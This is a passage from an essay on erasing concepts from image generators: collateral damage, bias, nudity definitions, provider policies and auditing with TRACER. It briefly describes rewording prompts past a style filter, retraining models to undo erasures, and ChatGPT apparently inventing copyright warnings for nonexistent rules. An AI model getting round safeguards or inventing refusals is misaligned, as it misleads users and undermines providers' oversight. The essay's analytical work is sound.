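Their remedy, ReCARE, collects words that CLIP associates with pictures of the target. It discards the words closest to the target and those unrelated to it, then trains the model to keep drawing the rest. For nudity, the words discarded as too close include "naked", which is sensible, but also "body", so the method does not directly protect a word that an anatomy teacher is almost certain to type.

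NudeNet's strict definition of nudity also encourages broad erasure. In *PEAK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the I2P prompts, and NudeNet found 582 exposed body parts, of which 264 (45%) were armpits, bellies or feet. A method gets credit for removing these, although they appear in ordinary pictures of beaches and physiotherapy exercises.

PEAK, their method, cut the 582 detections to six. It uses a sparse autoencoder, like the one Lei and Yao used to erase nudity from SDXL, to find the internal features that respond to the target. Jiang and colleagues also switched off separate groups of features to see what each controlled. Switching off the three features for breasts cut detections of breasts from 283 to seven, but it also cut detections of armpits from 115 to 38 and of bellies from 132 to 52. The model may have started dressing people more fully. Whatever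 the cause, an engineer who wants to remove only breasts and still allow swimwear will find this difficult.

Jiang and colleagues used everyday scenes to check whether erasing nudity damaged other images. PEAK did very well on this test, but everyday scenes contain few statues or medical drawings. EraseBench pairs nudity with the Venus de Milo, but its summary score for sensitive concepts combines erasure with preservation, so a method could score well even if it degraded images of the statue.

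### Changes in who appears in other pictures

An edit can also change the people in pictures unrelated to the target. Wei and colleagues generated pictures from prompts such as "a person walking down a street", then changed "person" to "man" or "woman" and compared the results. A positive score means the "person" pictures look more like the "man" pictures than the "woman" pictures. The original model scored 0.005, a slight tilt towards men. After ESD, it scored between 0.007 and 0.014, depending on the kind of concept erased. All four methods the team ran on this model raised the score slightly when they erased NSFW concepts.

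The team used the same approach for ethnicity, with white people as the reference group. They report that ESD consistently worsened both gender and ethnic bias, but in their own figures the bias score comparing white and Black people fell slightly after ESD, from 0.031 to between 0.024 and 0.028. Ablating Concepts was the method that made ethnic bias worse in every category, for both Black and Asian people.

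These shifts are small, and so was the test, which used 15 sets of prompts for gender and ten for ethnicity. The result also depends on the measure used to compare pictures. CLIP compares their meaning, but on a measure of visual structure, ESD barely changed the gender score, from 0.051 to between 0.046 and 0.052.

Individual prompts can change much more than the average. In one example, the team asked for two people riding an elephant. The original model's neutral pictures looked more like those of women, with a score of −0.106. After ESD erased "cat", they looked more like those of men, with a score of 0.092. One example doesn't show that erasing cats generally favours men, but a provider that checked only whether cats had been erased would miss this change.

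In 2022, OpenAI found that filtering sexual images out of DALL-E 2's training data made women appear less often in the model's pictures, because the filter had removed more images of women than of men. The company compensated by giving more weight in training to the kinds of images that the filter had made rarer. Removing sexual content before training therefore carries a similar risk to editing it out afterwards.

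### Methods that protect neighbours

Giving the erasure method a list of related concepts to preserve can reduce the damage to them. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added similar animals to this list one by one, pictures of those animals improved, though not to their original quality. But the more animals they added, the more the model regained its ability to generate cats. Newer methods try to improve this trade-off.

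Zhang and colleagues allow only edits that leave every listed concept unchanged, as in the Pissarro example. In their tests on ten objects, scores for the other objects fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for UCE and 19.5 for ESD. The method also removed the targets more thoroughly. On Flux, scores fell by 0.6 points, compared with 2.2 for UCE. The protection is exact only in theory, because Stable Diffusion mixes each word's embedding with information about its position and the other words.

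Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, leave the weights alone and instead adjust the value vectors in cross-attention while the picture forms. Their method, CARE, builds on AdaVD, which subtracts the part of each value vector that points towards the target. CARE subtracts along a different direction,

$$d = \Big(\tfrac{1}{M}B^{\top}B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t$$

where $t$ is the target's value vector, the $M$ rows of $B$ are the value vectors of concepts to keep, and $\gamma$ (gamma) sets the balance. The inverse shrinks whatever the target shares with the concepts in $B$. A very large $\gamma$ brings back AdaVD, and a small one gives more protection.

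For the arrows in the earlier example, with Pissarro as the only concept to keep and $\gamma = 0.5$, CARE removes 57% of Pissarro instead of 90%, and 87% of Monet instead of 100%. It removes almost 100% of Sisley, which is not on the list of concepts to keep, up from 90%.

Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and used FID to measure how far pictures of Mickey Mouse drifted. The score was 4.43 with CARE and 118.01 with MACE. AdaVD had already reached 5.72, so most of CARE's improvement over MACE was not new. Erasing Snoopy and Mickey together weakened the erasure of Mickey. In another test, protecting people too similar to Bruce Lee made him harder to erase. With $\gamma$ at 0.05, pictures of him hardly changed.

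Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested the hardest case for neighbouring concepts by erasing ten dog breeds at once. With their method, a classifier still recognised the remaining breeds in 91.9% of pictures, compared with 10.2% for UCE and 1.5% for MACE. However, the erased breeds still appeared 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.4% for MACE. That failure rate would be acceptable for dog breeds but far too high for sexual images of a real person.

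Their software automatically selects the neighbours from the titles of Wikipedia articles and discards topics with few page views. This is a convenient way to avoid obscure terms for dogs. For artists, it would protect Pissarro but probably not an illustrator without a Wikipedia article, who may have the most to lose.

The method that best protects neighbouring concepts may also differ by kind of concept. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, other concepts survived the erasure of Snoopy in 94.8% of pictures with PEAK, 95.1% with UCE and only 53.1% with MACE. After the erasure of Van Gogh, MACE did better than UCE, with 79.1% against 73.3%, and PEAK reached 81.6%. PEAK did well on both, but results for one character and one artist are limited evidence.

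Chatthee and colleagues also work directly with cosines, setting margins on them to control how far an edit changes a concept's meaning and to reduce damage to other concepts.

This is real progress, but the tests on styles are still too easy. Zhang's team and Upman's both checked painters such as Warhol and Caravaggio after erasing Van Gogh. Neither test shows whether a model could still produce Pissarro's style after Monet's was erased, which is where EMMA found that most methods fail.

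### Lawful uses of the target itself

Even an edit with no collateral loss would end every lawful use of its target. The table lists the main uses at stake.

| Erased concept | Lawful uses of the concept itself | Lawful uses at risk through entanglement |
|---|---|---|
| A painter's style | Studies, pastiche, lessons on technique, the painter's own drafts | Work in the manner of other painters of the same school |
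| A protected character | Some parodies, reviews and lessons; early versions out of copyright | Other cartoon animals, including newly invented ones |
| A logo | Street scenes, news illustrations, jokes about the brand | Signs and packaging of other brands |
| Nudity | Figure studies, medical and sex education, lawful erotica | Swimwear, sport, classical statues, ordinary people |

For styles, nearly everything in the middle column is lawful in the United States. An edit that removes 1,000 pictures of foggy harbours may not prevent a single infringement. It may protect some of the illustrator's commissions, but only by removing pictures that people were entitled to make. Erasing a style also does heavy damage to similar styles, so of the three erasures it has the worst ratio of lawful pictures lost to unlawful pictures prevented.

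Erasing a character destroys less legitimate use, because many pictures of a character such as Darth Vader would infringe copyright. It mainly harms parodists and critics whose work fair use might protect. A film reviewer can often use a still from the film instead, but a parodist usually needs a picture that does not exist yet, such as Darth Vader queuing at a food bank.

Most of the pictures lost by erasing nudity are also lawful. A painter who wants a reference for an unusual pose loses a cheap alternative to hiring a life model. A doctor who wants to show a patient where a scar will be, or a teacher preparing a lesson on puberty, may need a body that no stock photograph shows. But the unlawful pictures do far more harm than a copied cartoon. A provider releasing an image generator that anyone can download could reasonably accept a large loss of lawful use here, though the same loss would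 be hard to justify for erasing a style.

EraseBench and EMMA count recognisable pictures but do not record their purpose. A 20-point loss could therefore matter a great deal to medical teachers and very little to people making birthday cards. Counting requests by purpose would help, but users do not always state a purpose, and some would lie about it.

An edited model's failures can also be harder to notice than a filter's. When a filter blocks a picture, the user usually gets a message and can look elsewhere, whereas an edited model produces a different picture without warning. Anyone who asks for an orange and gets an orange-coloured blur will notice, but a nurse making a leaflet about breast lumps might not notice that the anatomy is slightly wrong.

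## Who decides what is hidden

A nurse who notices wrong anatomy in a generated image may never learn who caused it. The decision to remove the content could have come from a legislature, the company that runs the generator, or a researcher who typed a single word into an editing script.

The table shows who can usually start an erasure, define what it covers, contest it, and reverse it.

| | An artist's style | A protected character | Intimate images of a real person | Adult nudity in general |
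|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The provider, or the artist where a scheme exists | The rights holder or the provider | Legislatures for tools, the person shown for published pictures | The provider |
| Define | The provider, usually as a name | The rights holder and provider, within limits set by courts | The legislature | The provider, or whoever chose the detector's labels |
| Contest | Users, by complaining | Users and providers, by claiming fair use | Uploaders, with no guaranteed procedure in the US | Users, by complaining |
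| Reverse | The provider | The rights holder, by granting a licence | An adult, by consenting | The provider |

Anyone with a downloaded model can also try to reverse an erasure by training the model further, whatever the people in the table want.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

When Stability AI released version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion in November 2022, users found it harder to generate nudity, celebrities and the styles of popular artists. Fortune (2022) called the company's choices controversial. Only part of the change was deliberate, although it looked like a single policy.

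Stability AI filtered out nudity deliberately. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, argued that a model anyone can download should not learn about both children and pornography. "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Critics accused the company of censorship, and one group of users planned to raise money for unrestricted models.

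Users also noticed that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to a prompt no longer worked, and some assumed that the company had removed artists' work. Mostaque denied this. Stability AI had replaced OpenAI's text encoder with one trained on LAION's data, and fewer artists' and celebrities' names worked with the new encoder. The change accidentally gave Rutkowski, who had complained about imitations, some of what he wanted. Nobody had decided which names would stop working, so artists and users had no decision to appeal. Mostaque said that anyone who missed the names could train them back in.

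Stability AI loosened the nudity filter within weeks. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), it acknowledged that the filter had dramatically reduced the number of people in the training data, and said it made the change in response to users' complaints. The filter used a classifier that estimates how likely a picture is to be unsafe, and removed pictures that scored above a cut-off. The model card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, gives the cut-off as 0.1 for version 2.0 and 0.98 for the extra training that produced version 2.1. That extra training could therefore include a picture that the classifier rated 95% likely to be pornographic.

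Stability AI said the new filter still removed adult content, which seems overstated for a cut-off of 0.98. Mostaque's argument about children applied to both versions, but the users who wanted better pictures of people prevailed. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, later ran the I2P prompts through version 2.1 and counted 485 exposed body parts, 25% fewer than the 646 from version 1.4. In the ESD team's earlier test, version 2.0 had reduced the count by roughly half.

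### Living artists and studio styles

OpenAI has blocked requests for the style of a living artist since at least 2023, when it released DALL-E 3. It repeated the rule in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator it added to ChatGPT that March. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, the wording matches the 2023 version.

The rule protects artists without their having to ask, which helps those who have never heard of it. But OpenAI decides who counts as an artist and what counts as their style. The rule also covers only living artists, whereas copyright in the United States usually lasts for 70 years after an artist's death, so ChatGPT could freely imitate a dead painter's style while the heirs still owned the copyright in the paintings.

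Almost immediately after the rule was introduced, users filled social media with pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. OpenAI said it blocked the styles of individual living artists but allowed "broader studio styles", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*. Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded the studio and strongly opposes AI art, directed many of the films that users were imitating, so they could get much of his style by asking for Ghibli's.

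Users could not easily tell what the rule was either. In The Decoder's tests, ChatGPT produced some Ghibli-style pictures and refused others with a warning about copyright. The site suggested the language model might have improvised the warnings, so they could have described a restriction that did not exist.

An illustrator has more control under a scheme like that of DreamUp, a generator that the art site DeviantArt launched in 2022. *Creatives Fight Back* explains that artists could use a form to add their name, aliases and named works to a list of blocked phrases. Blocking titles helps against prompts such as "A painting of starry night", which don't name the artist. Users who posted a DreamUp picture on DeviantArt also had to credit the artists who had influenced it, and users could report imitations.

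Both schemes work mainly on words. In *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained about refusals. Another participant noticed that the request named the photographer Alex Webb and recommended describing the light and composition instead of naming him.

### From opt-out to opt-in for characters

When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in September 2025, it initially expected rights holders to opt out if they did not want their characters to appear. Users could generate characters from cartoon series such as *Rick and Morty* and *SpongeBob SquarePants*. According to Cartoon Brew, talent agencies and studios told their clients to opt out, and lawyers predicted lawsuits.

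OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised in *Sora update #1* to give rights holders controls closer to an opt-in system, which would let them specify how people could use their characters, "including not at all". He also planned to share revenue with those who took part, and warned that some unauthorised videos would still get through.

An opt-in system spares small rights holders from having to opt out of an app they may not know exists until their characters appear in it. But it lets the owner decide what is erased. A studio could refuse parodies that fair use might protect, or try to block the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse, which is out of copyright. Altman's post mentions neither problem.

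Sora already required consent for the faces of living users. When OpenAI announced Sora 2, it promised that people alone would decide who could use their likeness, and that they could withdraw permission or remove any video containing it. They could also see drafts containing their likeness that other people had made. These protections were much stronger than anything OpenAI offered illustrators, who could not inspect the pictures that users made in their style.

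Dead people can't give or withdraw permission. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. OpenAI acted only after complaints from family estates and an actors' union, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026).

The new system for characters did not last long. Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to license more than 200 characters to it. These included Mickey Mouse and Cinderella, and OpenAI was to pay in stock warrants instead of cash, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora to concentrate its staff and computing power elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the Disney deal was off and that no money had changed hands.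 Sora became unavailable on 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024).

Altman had said OpenAI would try different approaches in Sora and then apply them across its products. The app closed about seven months after launch, so it offers little evidence of how an opt-in system would handle disputes over parody or ownership.

### Company rules on adult content

The EU's ban on tools for making intimate images does not cover nudes of invented adults, so providers mostly write their own rules for such images. Midjourney blocks nudity, while the rule that X announced after the Grok scandal covers only the undressing of real people.

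OpenAI checks requests against its policies at several points. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, the company says, one set of classifiers screens the written request, another screens any pictures the user uploads, and a final check examines the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* says the newer model's safeguards have the same foundations. A user who gets a refusal cannot see how close the request came to being allowed.

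Politics can influence such rules even without legislation. The Decoder linked the debate over OpenAI's 2025 image rules to American pressure on AI companies to be "less woke". A provider that gives in to political pressure might permit more nudity or less, depending on who applies it.

### Which body parts count as nudity

Researchers make some of these decisions when they choose a detector's settings. NudeNet reports individual body parts, and each team decides which of them count as nudity. *Beyond Text Prompts* includes feet, armpits, bellies and men's chests. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses the same detector for its method, PAIR, but excludes all of these and buttocks. The supplement to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) describes an even narrower test that counted only exposed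 genitalia.

The table applies the three definitions to the 646 body parts that Gong and colleagues detected in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Exposed body part | Detections | *Beyond Text Prompts* | PAIR | *Safe Latent Diffusion* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genitalia | 31 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Female breasts | 183 | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| Buttocks | 44 | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
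| Male breasts | 46 | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Feet, armpits and bellies | 342 | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Total | 646 | 646 | 214 | 31 |

The same pictures contain 646, 214 or 31 examples of nudity, depending on the definition. (The teams also set NudeNet's confidence threshold differently, so their own totals would not match these exactly.)

The choice can even change which erasure method looks better. On the full list of body parts, Gong and colleagues found 95 detections after Ablating Concepts and 354 after the medium-strength version of Safe Latent Diffusion. If only genitalia count, Ablating Concepts has 11 detections and Safe Latent Diffusion has 8, so Safe Latent Diffusion does slightly better. These last numbers are too small to show which method is better, but a provider choosing between them would need to know which definition it cared about.

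Another detector might also disagree with NudeNet. Kim, Cha and colleagues tested the original Stable Diffusion model with NudeNet and with ImageGuard, which uses a language model to interpret the whole picture. ImageGuard flagged 51% of the images and NudeNet 30%.

Software can define the target as well as measure it. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, the user supplies a word such as "church", the language model GPT-5.0 expands it into phrases such as "gothic church" and "church tower", and the method erases mixtures of those phrases. This is sensible for churches, but for the illustrator of foggy harbours, the language model could include fog and harbours in its expansion of the style, and neither the illustrator nor the other painters of harbours would have a say.

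### Why "nudity" mostly means women

The word on the list can also introduce an unintended bias. Gong and colleagues generated 60 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from the one-word prompt "nudity", and NudeNet detected 89 female body parts and one male body part in them.

An edit to remove "nudity" therefore mainly targets pictures of naked women. The table shows how many exposed breasts and genitalia NudeNet found in images from the I2P prompts, before and after each method erased the concept.

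| Method | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 204 | 56 |
| UCE | 37 | 27 |
| ESD | 15 | 13 |
| Ablating Concepts | 7 | 19 |
| RECE | 8 | 10 |
| Selective Amnesia | 48 | 4 |

UCE removed 82% of the female body parts but only 52% of the male ones. Selective Amnesia was the only method in the table that removed a larger share of the male parts. Of the 56 male detections from the original model, 46 were bare chests, which many people would not regard as nudity. But the gap also appears for genitalia. Ablating Concepts cut female detections from 21 to one, while male detections stayed at ten.

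RECE, the team's own method, shows how the bias can survive a more thorough erasure. It starts with a UCE edit and then looks for an embedding $c'$ that still brings nudity back:

$$\min_{c'} \sum_i \lVert W_i^{\text{new}} c' - W_i^{\text{old}} c \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c' \rVert^2$$

Here $c$ is the embedding of "nudity", $W_i^{\text{old}}$ and $W_i^{\text{new}}$ are a cross-attention matrix before and after the edit, and $\lambda$ keeps $c'$ small to limit damage to other concepts. RECE erases the embedding it finds and repeats the search. Each search looks for an embedding that reproduces the original model's response to "nudity", which was almost entirely female.

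As a result, a man could get less protection from fake nudes than a woman, while an artist who draws women could lose more lawful pictures than one who draws men. An engineer could try separate targets for naked men and naked women, but only after someone notices the difference, which a provider that checked only the total number of detections would miss. The bias in who appears in unrelated pictures, which *EMMA* measured, would be even easier to overlook.

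### Provider discretion or an outside process

Providers have good reasons to want control over these decisions. They see new forms of abuse first and can change a filter within hours. They may also be liable if their safeguards fail, so it would be unfair to make them wait for a committee's permission to block something. Publishing every blocked phrase would help people look for ways around the list. If a provider is too strict, some users can switch to another.

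Providers often respond to whoever can put the most pressure on them. Stability AI loosened its filter after users complained. OpenAI changed its policy on characters after studios and agencies objected, and it acted on videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after an outcry from estates and a union. Each change may have been right, but an illustrator without an agent or a teenager depicted in a fake nude cannot count on the same attention.

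An outside process could reduce this inequality by requiring providers to give notice, hear appeals and publish lists of what they erase. A filter's refusal can serve as notice, but a provider would have to document an edit to the model. The nurse making a leaflet could then find out that the model could no longer depict some anatomy and use another tool.

Appeals against rules make more sense than appeals about every refused picture, which would be slow and expensive to hear. A single ruling that bare feet are not nudity would settle thousands of cases. Someone other than the team that wrote the rule should review it. For an open-weight model, the review also has to come before release.

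This would slow providers down somewhat, which matters most for intimate images. In an emergency, they could still block first and have the decision reviewed afterwards. That seems a reasonable compromise for a hosted service, where a mistaken block is easy to reverse.

### Finding erased concepts in the weights

A developer may not be able to keep its list of erased concepts secret for long. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) introduced TRACER, a program that identifies erased concepts by comparing an edited model's weights with the original's. It takes seconds and doesn't need to generate any pictures.

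TRACER first subtracts each original weight matrix from the edited one to get the change, $\Delta W$. It then calculates $\Delta W^{\top}\Delta W$, a table that shows which input directions the edit affected and how strongly. After some reweighting, so that large changes do not hide small ones, it adds compatible tables together into a "footprint", $G$. For any set of candidate words $S$, it measures the share of the footprint that the words explain:

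$$\phi(S) = \frac{\text{tr}(P_S\, G\, P_S)}{\text{tr}(G)}$$

The matrix $P_S$ keeps only the directions that the words' embeddings cover, and $\text{tr}$ adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal.

In the toy example from UCE, the edit changed the matrix from $(5, 3)$ to $(2, 3)$, so $\Delta W = (-3, 0)$, and the footprint has a 9 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. "Van Gogh", at $(1, 0)$, explains all of the footprint, and "bicycle", at $(0, 1)$, explains none. A similar painter whose embedding has a cosine of 0.9 with Van Gogh's would explain $0.9^2$, or 81%, on its own and might look like a second target, but it adds nothing once "Van Gogh" is in the set.

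TRACER adds words one at a time, each time choosing the one that best explains what the earlier words don't. It stops when the best remaining word stands out much less clearly than the previous choice did. The number of words added is an estimate of how many concepts the developer erased.

In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the program recovered the exact list of erased concepts from every UCE-edited model, including those with 20 erased concepts. For ESD models with five erased concepts, it recovered the full list 94% of the time. It also worked on Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. Comparing pictures from before and after the edit was much less reliable. For UCE models with five erased concepts, this method found only 37% of the concepts, even though the researchers had given it the number to find.

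TRACER's main results are for everyday objects, and it needs a list of candidate words that includes the erased concept. An illustrator can easily add their own name to the list, but an auditor might not think to include it.

A bigger limitation is that TRACER needs the original weights. A company that edits someone else's public model can expect outsiders to compare the two versions, but they can't do this when a developer publishes only the edited version of its own model. TRACER also cannot detect a prompt filter on a hosted service, or pictures that a developer left out of the training data.

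A regulator could partly solve this problem by requiring developers to submit the unedited weights in confidence. An auditor could then compare the declared list with the footprint. If a company claimed to have erased only nudity and the footprint also pointed to a politician's name, the auditor would have good reason to ask for an explanation. The auditor would still need documents and test pictures, because the program cannot determine why the company erased the name or whether the erasure works.

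The same technique could expose people who asked for protection. Deng and colleagues give the example of a provider that erases a few individuals for privacy reasons. Someone who recovered their names would know whom the provider had tried to protect and which erasures to attack. Providers should therefore be wary of erasing victims one by one from a public model. Blocking sexual edits to photographs of any real person would protect victims without singling them out.

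### One process for three kinds of request

An artist, a studio and a person shown in a fake nude could all make their requests on the same form. The provider would check who they are, record its decision, give a reason by a deadline and tell them how to appeal. Beyond that, the three requests need different rules.

| | Artist's style | Protected character | Intimate image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | Proof of identity | Proof of current rights | A statement that the person shown did not consent |
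| While the provider decides | Leave the style available | Block close copies, with exceptions for parody | Block at once |
| Published record | The artist's name, if they agree | The character and the versions covered | Totals only |
| When it ends | When the artist withdraws the request | When the rights expire | When the person shown consents, if they are an adult |

Using the same rules for styles, characters and sexual content would produce bad results. If a provider blocked styles as quickly as intimate images, one artist could have a way of painting harbours removed before the many others who share it could object. Copies of a fake nude could spread if the provider gave users time to argue before blocking it.

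The process would also need to protect people who had not made a request. Before agreeing to remove one illustrator's style from the weights, the provider should test how the removal affects the model's ability to produce similar artists' styles, and give those artists a chance to respond. A block on the illustrator's name would rarely need this step, because it leaves the model unchanged.

A system based only on requests would still leave NudeNet's labels unexamined, because no artist, studio or victim of a fake nude is likely to ask a provider to hide armpits. Providers would have to publish the labels they use and let teachers, doctors and other users challenge them.
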